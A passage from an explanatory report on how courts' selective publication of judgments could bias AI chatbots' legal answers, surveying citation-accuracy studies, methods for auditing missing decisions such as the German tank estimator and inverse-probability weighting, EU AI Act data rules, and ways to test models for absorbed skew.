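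Dahl and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and found that the models gave the same answer more consistently than their accuracy justified. An answer can therefore be wrong even if a model repeats it every time, though varying answers are still a good reason for doubt.

### Other languages and legal systems

Results vary much more outside English-speaking cities, which are an easy test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) checked 5,140 citations of legal provisions by 15 models and found that only 53% were correct. Nearly all the incorrect ones cited a real provision that didn't support the claim, which is harder for a reader to notice than an invented provision. GPT-5.4 was right 90% of the time and the weakest model 23%, so the choice of model may matter more to a Colombian user than the difference between Los Angeles and Sydney did to Curran's users.

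Models can also be much more accurate about a country's statutes than about its cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in exam essays. About 15% of the mentions of laws were false, compared with 67% of the mentions of precedents. Both figures come from the same essays, so neither the country's size nor the language can explain the difference. Judgments may have been missing from the training text, but models could also make more errors with precedents because there are far more of them to confuse than exam statutes.

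A chatbot might do poorly on the law of a non-English-speaking country because of the language or because of the law itself. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) separated the two by testing models on the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, and the Saudi data protection law, each in English and Arabic. Three free models correctly named the article covering a topic 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR, but only 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. Switching between English and Arabic made little difference.

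The models also gave 91% of their false citations a confidence score of at least 0.8 out of 1, so the scores were no safeguard against these errors. Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers because of limits on free use, and stronger models may do better. But the gap between the two laws is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

The strongest models now do very well on exam-style questions about the main rules of large jurisdictions. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains questions on 55 legal issues in China, California and Germany. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got at least 97% right on each jurisdiction. These scores overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only questions on which three other strong models had agreed. Smaller models did much worse on German law. Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 95% right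 on China, 91% on California and 61% on Germany.

Even the strongest models often cited the wrong legal sources for correct answers, and letting models search a collection of legal texts only slightly improved their combined scores for answers and sources. Exam-style questions may also overstate how well models give advice. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of Chinese legal tasks, most strong models scored higher on exam questions than on consultations, where they first had to sort out a client's facts.

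### Foreign rules for local questions

A chatbot can also give a correct account of the wrong country's law. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese, without naming a country. They recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers used.

Without further instructions, the American-made models applied US rules to 29% of the English prompts, and most of their other answers compared several countries or stayed general. When the researchers told all seven models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts used US rules, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. With that instruction, the Chinese-made models applied US rules to 81% of the English prompts, compared with 70% for the American-made models.

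This fits a training corpus in which most English text about taxes or employment concerns the United States. Wang and Suresh stress that they can't separate the effect of the training text from other causes, such as the people who rated answers during fine-tuning or hidden instructions from the companies. Real users also give more clues about where they are than a five-word prompt does. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark that marks answers down for assuming American rules without a reason, treats a currency other than the dollar as a sign that the user is outside the United States. A homeowner who mentions a £6,000 bathroom gives such a clue.

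Naming the country doesn't always prevent confusion. Yang and colleagues also gave models a set of legal conclusions and asked which belonged to China, California and Germany. GPT-5.6 matched all of them correctly for 44% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 41% and Claude Opus 4.8 for 87%. Because all three models did well on the simpler questions, this large gap suggests that the answer format may have caused some of the failures.

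Readers may not notice when a model borrows a rule from another legal system. Alrajeh asked models which articles of the Saudi law grant rights that exist in the GDPR but not in Saudi Arabia, such as the right to move one's data to another company. When models invented an article, they used numbers from the Saudi law, never the GDPR's own, so a reader could not tell from the article number that the right was European.

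### Several explanations for a weak score

A model may know little about a court or place because its training text contains too few judgments from there. It may also score poorly because lawyers write less about the place, fewer people live there, the law changed recently, or the model is weak in the language. Most of these tests leave several explanations open. Alrajeh's comparison, for example, rules out language, but the GDPR is also older, applies to far more people and has much more commentary than the Saudi law.

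Researchers could isolate the effect of publication by comparing courts that apply the same statutes in the same language but publish different shares of their judgments. German states come close to this. Bavaria and Rhineland-Palatinate apply the same federal civil code, but Bavaria publishes nearly four times as large a share of its judgments. Bavaria also has about three times as many people, so researchers would need to compare several states to separate the effect of publication from that of population.

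*AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) includes a test that uses the same yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance for each US state. State statutes are public, so if a model answers much more accurately for some states than for others, unpublished judgments are unlikely to be the main reason.

None of these tests measures whether a model can accurately estimate how often each side wins. A chatbot could cite every provision on building contracts correctly and still misjudge the homeowner's chances, and only a test that requires it to estimate win rates would reveal this.

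Dahl and colleagues came closest to testing for this bias when they asked language models whether a higher court had affirmed or reversed a ruling. GPT-4 got about 49% of the appeals court cases wrong, little better than chance. This shows that it couldn't reliably recall the outcomes of individual cases, but not how often it predicts that appeals succeed.

On another task, the models had to name the justice who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, and they did choose a few justices far more often than those justices had written opinions. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, a famous justice of the early nineteenth century, and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is better known for his dissents.

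## How to measure what is missing from a collection

Researchers need to know what is missing from a collection before they can tell whether missing judgments explain a chatbot's mistakes. An audit compares the collection with a fuller record of the courts' work. This can be quick where courts publish detailed statistics, but elsewhere researchers have to reconstruct the total themselves.

### Court statistics

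The easiest audit is to divide the number of decisions in the collection by the number the courts report, separately for each court, year and type of case. Liebman, Roberts and colleagues (2020) did this in *Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions* for Henan, a Chinese province of nearly 100 million people. Its courts completed 685,890 cases in 2014, and the provincial high court's website had 286,101 documents from that year, just under 42%. The rates of individual courts ranged from 14% to 83%. The province-wide rate for administrative cases, in which people challenge the authorities, was 59%.

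The average intermediate court released enough documents to cover 56% of its cases, and the average basic court only 40%. Courts are supposed to post a first-instance judgment only after any appeal is over, and the researchers think some lower-court judges don't find out when an appeal has ended.

These rates are upper limits, because a court can issue several decisions in one case, for example one on jurisdiction and another on the claim itself. But 110,134 of the cases ended in mediation, and the rules did not require courts to post those. Without them, the average court's rate rises to 52%, and one county court has 9% more documents than cases. Somebody checking whether Henan's courts obey the posting rules should leave the mediated cases out, but they belong in a study of what a model could learn about how disputes in Henan end, because some end by agreement.

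Liebman and colleagues got the 2014 totals from a contact inside the court system. When they presented the results in Henan in 2017, judges and scholars told them that 2014 was ancient history, and one judge predicted that a new count would show courts disclosing 80% to 90% of their cases. They then found public work reports with 2016 totals for 55 courts. The average disclosure rate was 54%, up from 42% for the same courts in 2014, and the lowest was 26%.

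If the statistics also include outcomes, they can show which way the collection is skewed. For example, if claimants won 30% of all cases but 59% of the published ones, the odds formula implies that courts were more than three times as likely to publish a win as a loss.

An audit of a court website should use the copy that the model's developer used, because courts add decisions and sometimes delete them. Auditors learn little about a model trained on a 2022 copy by checking the site today. They should also count the decisions again after the developer's filters have run, since the filters can remove short rulings that the court published.

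### Sampling dockets

Statistics show how many decisions are missing but seldom which ones. With access to dockets, a researcher can draw a random sample of cases, search for each one in the collection, and compare the cases found with those missing. Siegelman and Donohue compared job discrimination lawsuits in this way, as did Boyd, Kim and Schlanger.

A fairly small sample can give a useful publication rate. If 40 of 400 randomly chosen cases are in the collection, the rate is 10%, give or take about three percentage points. Comparing outcomes requires a larger sample, because 40 published cases are too few to show reliably how often each side wins. When published decisions are rare, it is more efficient to sample published and unpublished cases separately, as Siegelman and Donohue did, and then weight each group by its true share of all cases.

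Much of the work is matching the court's cases to those in the database. A database may write a docket number differently from the court, or list several joined cases under one number, and either can make a published decision look missing. Researchers should check some of the apparent gaps by hand. Matching individual cases is still better than comparing totals, as Rantanen's study of the Federal Circuit showed.

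The method depends on public dockets. According to the Hinrich Foundation's *The case of the missing cases*, China has no equivalent of PACER, and a later settlement can make a published decision disappear. German court files are generally closed to outsiders.

### Counting with case numbers

Even without statistics or dockets, the case numbers on published judgments may help estimate the total number of cases. Chinese courts number their cases in sequence each year, separately for each subdivision, such as first-instance criminal cases. A judgment numbered 1,150 therefore shows that the subdivision had at least 1,150 cases that year.

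Estimating the total from such numbers is known as the German tank problem. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated how many tanks Germany was building from serial numbers on captured ones. The formula needs only the highest number seen, m, and the count of different numbers seen, k:

estimated total = m × (1 + 1/k) − 1

France (2026) gives a short argument for the formula above in *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*, a paper about robots that search for the source of a smell. There are m − k unseen numbers below the highest known number, m. The k known numbers divide this range into k gaps, counting the one below the lowest number, so an average gap contains (m − k) ÷ k unseen numbers. The gap above m is of the same kind, so it has the same expected length. Adding one average gap to m gives m + (m − k) ÷ k.

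Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021) derive the same result from probability theory in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*. If k numbers are drawn at random from a sequence running from 1 to N, the highest is on average k(N + 1) ÷ (k + 1). Replacing that average with the highest number observed, m, and solving for N gives the formula.

China Data Lab, which produced the Chinese estimates, illustrates the method in *Missing Cases in China's Courts* with seven case numbers: 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11. Four numbers below 11 are missing, so the average gap is 4 ÷ 7, or about 0.6. Adding this to 11 gives an estimate of 11.6, which rounds to 12 cases.

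Suppose a subdivision has 200 published judgments, and the highest case number is 1,150. The 950 unseen numbers fall into 200 gaps, an average of 4.75 per gap. Adding that average to 1,150 gives an estimate of about 1,155 cases, so the publication rate is 200 ÷ 1,155, or 17%. The typical chance error in this total is about five cases. With three published judgments and a highest number of 40, the same formula gives 52 cases, with a typical error of about 13.

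The statisticians estimated that Germany produced 327 tanks in August 1942. German records showed 342, while conventional intelligence had estimated 1,550. The statistical estimate for June 1940 was less accurate, at 169 against a true figure of 122, but the intelligence estimate for that month was 1,000.

*Addressing Missingness in Serialized Bureaucratic Data* (Wu, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Chinese courts. This produced the national publication rates by case type given earlier, as well as rates for individual courts. The current estimates use more than 140 million judgments from 3,638 courts, published between 2013 and 2022 (Wu and Yang, *Missing Cases in China's Courts*).

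China doesn't systematically publish totals for individual courts, so the team built its own test from the work reports of a random sample of 300 courts and internal statistics from Henan, which together gave 110 data points. The median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones. A 9.5% error in the total has a small effect on the publication rate, turning a true rate of 40% into about 37% or 44%. However, the test can only include courts with recorded totals, and those may also be the courts that number their cases most carefully.

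The formula assumes that the known case numbers are a random sample. Courts don't choose which judgments to publish at random, but the formula still works if their choice is unrelated to the case number. If a court published only claimants' wins, the formula would still give a good estimate of its total number of cases, provided the wins were spread over the whole year. If the court stopped publishing in September, the formula would miss the last quarter's cases. Copying the website too early causes the same problem, because many cases from the end of a year are still undecided months later.

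Some Chinese courts have redacted case numbers, so researchers can count those judgments but can't place them in the sequence. If only a few numbers are redacted at random, the estimated total barely changes. If a court redacts the numbers of its latest cases, or doesn't publish those cases, the estimate will be too low. Researchers can't estimate the total for a subdivision that publishes nothing, and leaving it out of the average makes the court system look more open than it is.

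Cases that end without a judgment cause a different error. The subdivision numbers each case before the outcome is known, so a withdrawn or mediated case uses up a number without producing a text. Suppose 400 of the 1,155 cases ended that way. The courts then published 200 of 755 judgments, or 26%, although the published share of all cases is still 17%. In 2016 the Supreme People's Court began requiring courts to release the case numbers of most withheld decisions and the reasons for withholding them. This would have helped separate withheld judgments from cases that ended without one, but few courts were doing so by early 2019.

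The estimate also has to use the right sequence. According to *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022), German tank manufacturers received blocks of a hundred serial numbers and used only part of each block, so the statisticians had to estimate each block separately. For sequences with an unknown starting point, Clark and colleagues estimate the total as s × (1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1, where s is the distance between the lowest and highest of the k observed numbers.

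German file numbers also contain a running number and a year, but courts there publish so small a share of their decisions that the method would often fail. Berlin's regional court published 106 civil judgments in two years, spread over dozens of chambers. Where each chamber numbers its own cases, a researcher might have only one number per chamber and year, and the typical error of the estimate would be more than half of the true total.

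### Linking partial records

Public bodies sometimes release the missing information in separate pieces. American federal judges usually announce criminal sentences in court without writing an opinion, so collections of opinions contain few sentencing decisions. The US Sentencing Commission publishes data on the crime, the sentence and the defendant's background, but not the judge's name. The Federal Judicial Center's data include docket numbers, and PACER shows which judge was assigned to each docket number.

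In *JUSTFAIR*, Ciocanel, Topaz and colleagues (2020) linked these sources by matching records on details that appear in more than one source, such as the district, the date and the length of the sentence. They also added information about the judges from Wikipedia. The resulting database has nearly 600,000 sentences from 2001 to 2018, each with the judge who imposed it. Researchers can use such a database to check whether the sentences in published opinions are typical.

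Linking sentencing records to dockets leaves gaps. Federal courts sentence roughly 70,000 people a year, so the database probably covers less than half of the sentences from those years. If a court gave two people the same sentence on the same day, researchers may be unable to tell which record belongs to which docket. This probably happens most in busy courts that give standard sentences for common offences, so the linked records may contain too few routine cases.

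### Weighting the published decisions

Once an audit has produced publication rates, researchers can use them to correct a figure such as the share of claims that succeed. They weight each published decision by one divided by its chance of publication, so that it also represents similar decisions that are missing. A decision with a 10% chance of publication counts ten times. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

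In this invented example, two courts handle the same kind of claim:

| Court | Cases decided | Published | Wins among published | Weight | Estimated wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 | 100 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| B | 1,000 | 20 | 14 | 50 | 700 |
| Both | 1,200 | 120 | 54 (45%) | | 780 (65%) |

Claimants won 45% of the published cases, mainly because court A publishes so much more than court B. The weighted estimate is 65%.

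Correcting for the mix of courts gives an accurate result only if wins and losses have the same chance of publication within each court. An audit based on totals or case numbers, like the Chinese one, gives the chance of publication for each court, year and type of case, but doesn't measure outcomes. It can therefore correct the mix of courts but not a preference for publishing wins. Measuring that preference requires dockets or statistics that include outcomes.

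High weights also make an estimate unstable. Each published judgment from court B stands for 50 cases, so if claimants had won 12 of its 20 published cases instead of 14, the estimated win rate for both courts would fall from 65% to 57%. By the earlier Berlin counts, a published civil judgment of the regional court would need a weight of 118 and one from the higher administrative court a weight of about 2. A developer could use such weights to decide how often each judgment appears in training, but a model that sees one judgment 118 times would mostly learn that judgment and little about the 117 others it stands for.

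Weighting cannot make up for a group of cases with no published decisions, because there are no decisions to weight. For example, if no county court ruling about a homeowner's text message is public, no formula can recover what the judges said.

### Bounds without assumptions

Even if nobody knows how the courts chose what to publish, a collection can still be used to set limits on the true figure, as it was for China's civil cases. If a collection contains 10% of a country's rulings on builders' bills, and builders won 60% of those, their win rate across all the rulings is between 6%, if they lost all the rest, and 96%, if they won all the rest.

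The gap between the two limits always equals the unpublished share, here 90 percentage points. Collecting more years of judgments at the same rate doesn't narrow it. At a German publication rate of 3.5%, the gap is 96.5 points, so the published judgments alone barely narrow the range of possible answers.

Liebman and colleagues show that the limits can be useful when a larger share of cases is published. They hand-coded a random sample of 500 published administrative cases from Henan and found that 47% were really disputes between private parties, such as when someone sues the land registry to defeat a neighbour's claim to a house. Since 59% of administrative cases were online, the share among all administrative cases lies between 28% and 69%. Even 28% would contradict the common view that these lawsuits are nearly always citizens' protests against the state.

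The researchers checked this in two other ways. First, they looked at courts with a disclosure rate above 65%, where the share was 38%. That figure comes from only 63 cases, so the difference from 47% could easily be chance. Such courts also may not be typical. In Henan, the courts that posted the most cases also posted more of the divorce judgments that the rules required them to redact or withhold. Second, one of the researchers presented the finding to judges and law professors in four Chinese cities, and most of those who commented recognised the pattern from their own work.

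A modest assumption can narrow the limits considerably. Suppose someone familiar with the courts is confident that the courts are at most three times as likely to publish a builder's win as a loss, and vice versa. If builders win 60% of published cases, the published odds are 1.5. By the odds formula, the true odds are between 0.5 and 4.5, so builders win between 33% and 82% of all cases. That is still a wide range, but it rules out the claim that builders almost always lose. The factor of three is a judgment, and readers can replace it with their own.

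### Correcting for settlements

Even a complete collection of judgments would leave out the disputes that settled. Economists often correct for this with a method that James Heckman published in 1979, but it also needs data on the settled cases, which are rarely public. *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations* (Hylton and Kim, 2023) proposes a correction that uses only appeal decisions.

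One model assumes that the two sides in a dispute fight an appeal only if the award at stake is larger than their combined costs divided by the difference between their estimates of the claimant's chances. If the appeal would cost them $800 in total and their estimates are 20 percentage points apart, the threshold is $4,000, and they settle any smaller dispute. Appeal decisions therefore include too few small awards. This also hides differences between groups. If courts give one group lower awards, more of that group's disputes fall below the threshold, and the awards that remain visible are unusually large for that group.

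Nobody records the threshold, so Hylton and Kim estimate it along with the awards. They use the number of lawyers and the length of the decision as signs of cost. They use who was accused of fault and who had won at trial as signs of how far the two sides disagreed.

One test of the method used 136 appeal decisions about wrongful deaths in Louisiana from 1901 to 1950, in which the average award was $6,872. In an ordinary regression that accounted for the victim's wage, occupation and some family circumstances, survivors of white victims received $4,006 more than survivors of Black victims. With the correction, the gap was $6,152.

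Hylton and Kim call the application largely a "proof of concept", and it should not count for more. The uncertainty range for the corrected gap is about $3,800 to $8,500, which includes the uncorrected figure. The method assumes that people litigate because both sides are too optimistic, and that the errors follow a bell curve. Without data on settled cases, Hylton and Kim could not check whether the correction moved the estimate closer to the truth. The method also corrects only for settlement, so a court's choice of which decisions to publish would need a separate correction.

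### The EU's rule on representative data

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will give some developers a reason to carry out such audits. The Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because a homeowner asks it about a builder's bill.

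For high-risk systems that involve training a model, Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's rights, and identify gaps that could stop them from complying. The article sets no minimum publication rate and prescribes no audit method.

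These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply to the listed uses, including those in the courts, from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Some other high-risk systems have until 2028. The amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). That could help auditors, because comparing published with unpublished judgments may require details about people's health or origin.

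Lawyers could disagree about what the training data have to represent. For the highest courts, a developer could reasonably argue that a tool for finding precedents only needs the decisions that lawyers cite. That argument is much weaker for a tool that suggests how a local court should decide an ordinary tenancy dispute, if its training data contain only the 1% of such judgments that judges picked as interesting. The developer of a court tool may also have built it on another company's general model, whose training text it can't inspect. But the courts that order these tools hold their own unpublished judgments, so they could give an auditor the full record that outside researchers have to estimate.

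## How to test whether a model has absorbed the skew

Even a complete audit describes only a model's training text, and the model's answers may be more accurate than that text. People seldom write that somebody is breathing, because everybody knows it. Researchers call this mismatch between text and the world reporting bias (*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, 2026). A current chatbot can still answer correctly that people breathe all the time. Similarly, a model could be trained mostly on contested judgments and still learn from a government table that most county court claims end in default.

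Scientific publishing has the same problem. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) estimates how under-represented negative results are in three fields and argues that automated research systems could amplify the distortion 2.18 times. That figure comes from rough estimates, not from testing a system. Four kinds of test could show whether missing judgments change a model's legal answers.

### Asking how often claimants win

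Researchers can ask a model how often an outcome occurs and compare its answer with the true rate and the rate in published decisions. They first define a narrow class of cases by court, year, type of claim and what counts as a win. Court statistics or a sample of dockets gives the true rate, and a search of the published decisions gives the other. They then ask the model many times, with web search off, how many of 100 such claims succeed.

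Suppose claimants win 30% of all cases and 59% of the published ones, and the model answers 55%. The odds formula works by multiplication, so distances are easier to compare on the log-odds scale, which takes the natural logarithm of the odds:

| | Win rate | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Published cases | 59% | 1.43 | 0.36 |
| Model's answer | 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 |

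In log-odds, the published rate is 1.21 above the true rate and the model's answer is 1.05 above it, so the answer is 1.05 ÷ 1.21, or about 87%, of the way from the true rate to the published rate. Plain percentages give almost the same result here, but not for rare outcomes. If the true rate is 0.5%, the published rate 7% and the model's answer 3%, the answer is 38% of the way to the published rate in percentage points but 67% of the way in log-odds.

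The 87% is an illustration, not an established measure. A model that always answered 50% would score 70% in the same example. Researchers therefore need to test many classes of cases, including some where courts mostly publish losses. If the true rate is 30% and the published rate is 11%, a model that has absorbed the skew should answer well below 30%, while the other model would still answer 50%. Answers that rise and fall with the published rates, among classes with similar true rates, would be evidence that a model has absorbed the skew.

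*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states, which could supply the true rates. Claimants lost 44%, won 22% and settled 34%. They therefore won 22% of all cases but 33% of those that did not settle, so a question about how often claimants win must specify whether to count settled cases. Researchers would still have to look up each case in the collections of opinions to get the rates among published cases.

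Nobody appears to have run this test on court outcomes, but researchers have asked models for other rates. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with official US data on subjects such as health, jobs and arrests. Scores run from 0, for a model no better than an uninformed guess, to 100, for answers indistinguishable from the real data. On the simpler questions, the best open models averaged 41 when asked directly for a probability. On harder questions, where the models tested included GPT-4.1, giving the overall average for every group would have scored 46, matching or beating nearly every model.

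In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked eleven models for population statistics and for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. In *OpenEstimate* (2025), models' estimates were often no better than estimates from a handful of real observations. These are general estimation errors, so a legal test must also check whether the answers err towards the rate in published decisions.

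*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials and asking them to estimate each trial's chance of success. It hypothesizes that models will be too optimistic because journals favour positive results.

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four recent models a related question, whether cancer trials would run to completion. The models were too pessimistic: their average forecasts were 66% to 71%, but 75% of the trials finished. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a completed trial can still show that a drug failed.

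### Forecasting published and unpublished cases

Another test uses a model's forecasts for individual cases. Researchers collect the early filings of lawsuits that are still pending when the model's training ends, and ask the model for the probability of each outcome. After the courts have decided, they sort the cases by whether the decision was published and match the two groups on court, type of claim and kind of party. They compare the model's accuracy and calibration between the groups. A model is well calibrated if claimants win about 60% of the cases in which it gives them a 60% chance.

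The direction of a model's errors is stronger evidence of skew than lower accuracy on unpublished cases, since those cases may be harder to predict. In the example with 1,000 decisions, claimants won 59% of the published cases and 28% of the unpublished ones. A model whose forecasts of a claimant's chance of winning average 55% in both groups is nearly right about the published cases but far too high on the unpublished ones. A model whose forecasts average 30% looks badly wrong on the published cases but is the better guide for a new claimant.

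The forecasts must use only information available at the time. Lera and colleagues did this by leaving out the document that recorded the outcome and everything else filed on or after its date. Their statistical model, which was not a chatbot, picked the right outcome 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. Because their cases were filed by 2022, the results may be in current chatbots' training data, so a new test needs newer cases.

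Fezzi's cancer study shows how much this matters. The models saw only a trial's design, without its title or number, yet they returned the correct registry number for 43% to 69% of 675 trials. Fezzi also measured how often a model gave a completed trial a higher chance of completion than a stopped one, where guessing scores 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90% on the older trials and 72% on 136 trials that the registry first listed as finished on or after 1 December 2025, when GPT-5.5's training data end. GPT-5.5 fell from 84% to 65%. Some of the drop may be because the newer trials were harder to predict.

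The registry entries also contained clues to the outcomes. When a clinical trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number actually enrolled, so a low number is a sign of failure. Courts update their dockets too, so researchers should copy the filings while a case is pending, before any updates can reveal the outcome.

Removing the parties' names from older cases does not ensure that a model forecasts the rulings without already knowing them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found that knowledge of later events affected legal forecasts less than forecasts in the other fields it tested. But in one appeal, all five claims behind a forecast described the ruling the model was supposed to predict.

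*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared nine models on court decisions from five European countries. All nine were less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. Two models whose training data ended before 2025 lost 2.1 and 2.4 points, which is within the range of the other seven, so memory of the older decisions probably doesn't explain the drop. Most of the tasks involved identifying the type of document or dispute. The test used only published decisions, so it shows how to compare decisions by date but not how models perform on unpublished cases.

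Companies replace their models quickly, which is a problem when a test has to wait for courts to decide. In the week or so between two rounds of Fezzi's study, Google began answering requests for one Gemini model with a newer one. Researchers should therefore collect all the forecasts at the start and store them until the judgments arrive.

### Training the same model on different collections

Researchers who train a small model themselves can choose its training data. They could train one copy on published decisions and an identical copy on a fuller set, then ask both how often claimants win. Because the fuller set contains more text, which can improve a model by itself, they should also train a third copy on a random sample of the fuller set with as many words as the published decisions. If the copy trained on published decisions gives about 59% and the copy trained on the random sample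 gives about 30%, selection is the likely cause of the difference.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues used the same basic design for grammar and general knowledge in *Under the Influence* (2026). They trained small models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the text and once without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked whether the second model had failed to learn it.

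*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) used 428,000 Ukrainian court decisions from three periods to train the same kinds of model on different sets of judgments. General-purpose models retrained on the periods in chronological order kept what they had learned earlier, but the reverse order caused severe forgetting. A test of how publication affects a model should therefore train each copy of the model on its decisions in a comparable order.

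Several existing records could supply the data:

- PACER has reasoned appeals decisions that the commercial databases lack, including many of the 5,000 that McAlister's team found.
- The copy of Chinese judgments that Liebman and his co-authors used still includes texts later removed from the official website. A model could learn from the copy with and without them, which would measure the effect of removal but not of judgments that courts never posted.
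- Ovcharov counts 134 million decisions from Ukraine's public register. Researchers could imitate German practice by keeping about 1% of the ordinary civil judgments and favouring the unusual ones, so they would know exactly how they had skewed the set.

Testing with invented facts takes fewer resources. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) continued training an existing model on fictitious facts that it could not have learned elsewhere. Researchers could do the same with an invented country whose courts publish more wins than losses. They could then add a page of official statistics with the true win rate and see whether the model's answer changes.

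A small model trained mostly on judgments would show that skew can enter a model, but not how much of it remains in a commercial chatbot. Adding news, textbooks and forum posts in stages to all the training sets would show how much of the skew other writing corrects.

### Tracing an answer to its training texts

If a chatbot tells the homeowner that her text message to the builder does not count as notice, researchers may want to know which training texts led to that answer. The best-known tracing methods, called influence functions, estimate how the answer would change if the model were retrained without a given text, since actually retraining a large model once for every text is impractical.

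The methods instead calculate how training on a text would shift the model's parameters and how training on the answer would shift them, and give the text a high score if the two shifts are in similar directions. More careful versions also correct for how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction, which takes at least one further pass through the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues reduced the computation by scoring a sample of five million sentences. The methods require access to the model's parameters and training text, so outsiders can use them on open models such as Comma but not on the leading chatbots.

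The results are only partly reliable. The theory assumes that training has reached a point where small changes no longer improve the model, which is rarely true. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study in which the documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring texts in only 30% to 55% of cases. In their own experiments, where they knew which sentences had taught the model each pattern, the high-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern.

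Base rates are especially difficult to trace to training documents because they are spread over thousands of judgments. Yu and colleagues varied how many documents taught their model each invented fact. With one document per fact, the TRAK method found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 per fact, it found less than 10%. EK-FAC, which takes more computation, fell from 70% to 45%. Simple word matching did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

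Yu and colleagues found that the standard methods average over a whole document, although the evidence is in a few words, and give almost no weight to words the model already predicts with confidence. Both problems would affect tests on court decisions, where a single predictable line such as "the claim is dismissed" can state the outcome of a long judgment. Counting only the highest-scoring words and correcting for the model's confidence raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

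For tracing a win rate to its sources, influence scores for whole groups of texts, such as judgments, news and official statistics, would be more useful than a list of single judgments. But influence functions can miss the combined effect of a group. Tracing is more promising for a skewed norm that comes from one famous appeal. If that appeal and its retellings scored highest, and a small model trained without them stopped giving the skewed answer, that would be good evidence that they were the source.

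### Other explanations for a skewed answer

A model can give a skewed answer for reasons unrelated to missing judgments. For example, people who rate answers during fine-tuning may prefer a cautious reply such as "about half". Researchers can check for this by comparing the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model when the developer releases both. Plečko and colleagues made this comparison for their population statistics and found no consistent difference, but legal questions could give a different result.

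Web search can hide a skew or introduce one, so researchers should ask each question with and without search. In a preliminary experiment by Hobor and colleagues, search made accurate models worse and weaker ones slightly better. Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 sets of questions on which it had scored zero, and it scored zero again.

A model's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the study by Plečko and colleagues, the best score on the simpler questions was 41 when models estimated a probability, but 22 when the researchers inferred it from the models' answers about a single person. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked three older models which side should win real cases. They agreed with the court 46% to 54% of the time, and more often with each other. One explanation in the study is that condensing each case to five paragraphs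 favoured one side. Researchers should therefore ask in several ways, and separate questions about who should win from questions about how often claimants do win.

A model can give the right answer for one type of claim because its training data included commentary or statistics about that type, and still be wrong about others. Researchers can therefore include in the test some true rates that they calculate from dockets and publish only afterward, so that no model has been trained on them.

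### Why norms are harder to test than outcomes

No official statistics show how often county court judges accept a text message as notice. To find out, researchers could read the unpublished rulings, but many exist only as a few spoken sentences. They could also describe the bathroom dispute to a sample of judges and ask how they would rule, but judges may answer a questionnaire differently from how they decide cases in a busy courtroom.

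Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. If an appeal court has required formal written notice but most local judges accept a text message, a model that quotes the appeal ruling gets the doctrine right but local practice wrong. A homeowner needs to know both, so researchers should score doctrine and practice separately.

The training experiment is also harder for norms. Sindlinger and colleagues require a feature that researchers can filter out of the text and that the model learns from particular examples. A search can find rulings that mention text messages, but it can't easily find every ruling that affects what counts as a fair chance to fix a fault, because judges express that standard in many ways. Researchers could solve this by inventing a legal system and writing every ruling themselves, but that would not show what real judges do.

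### Whether courts should wait for better data

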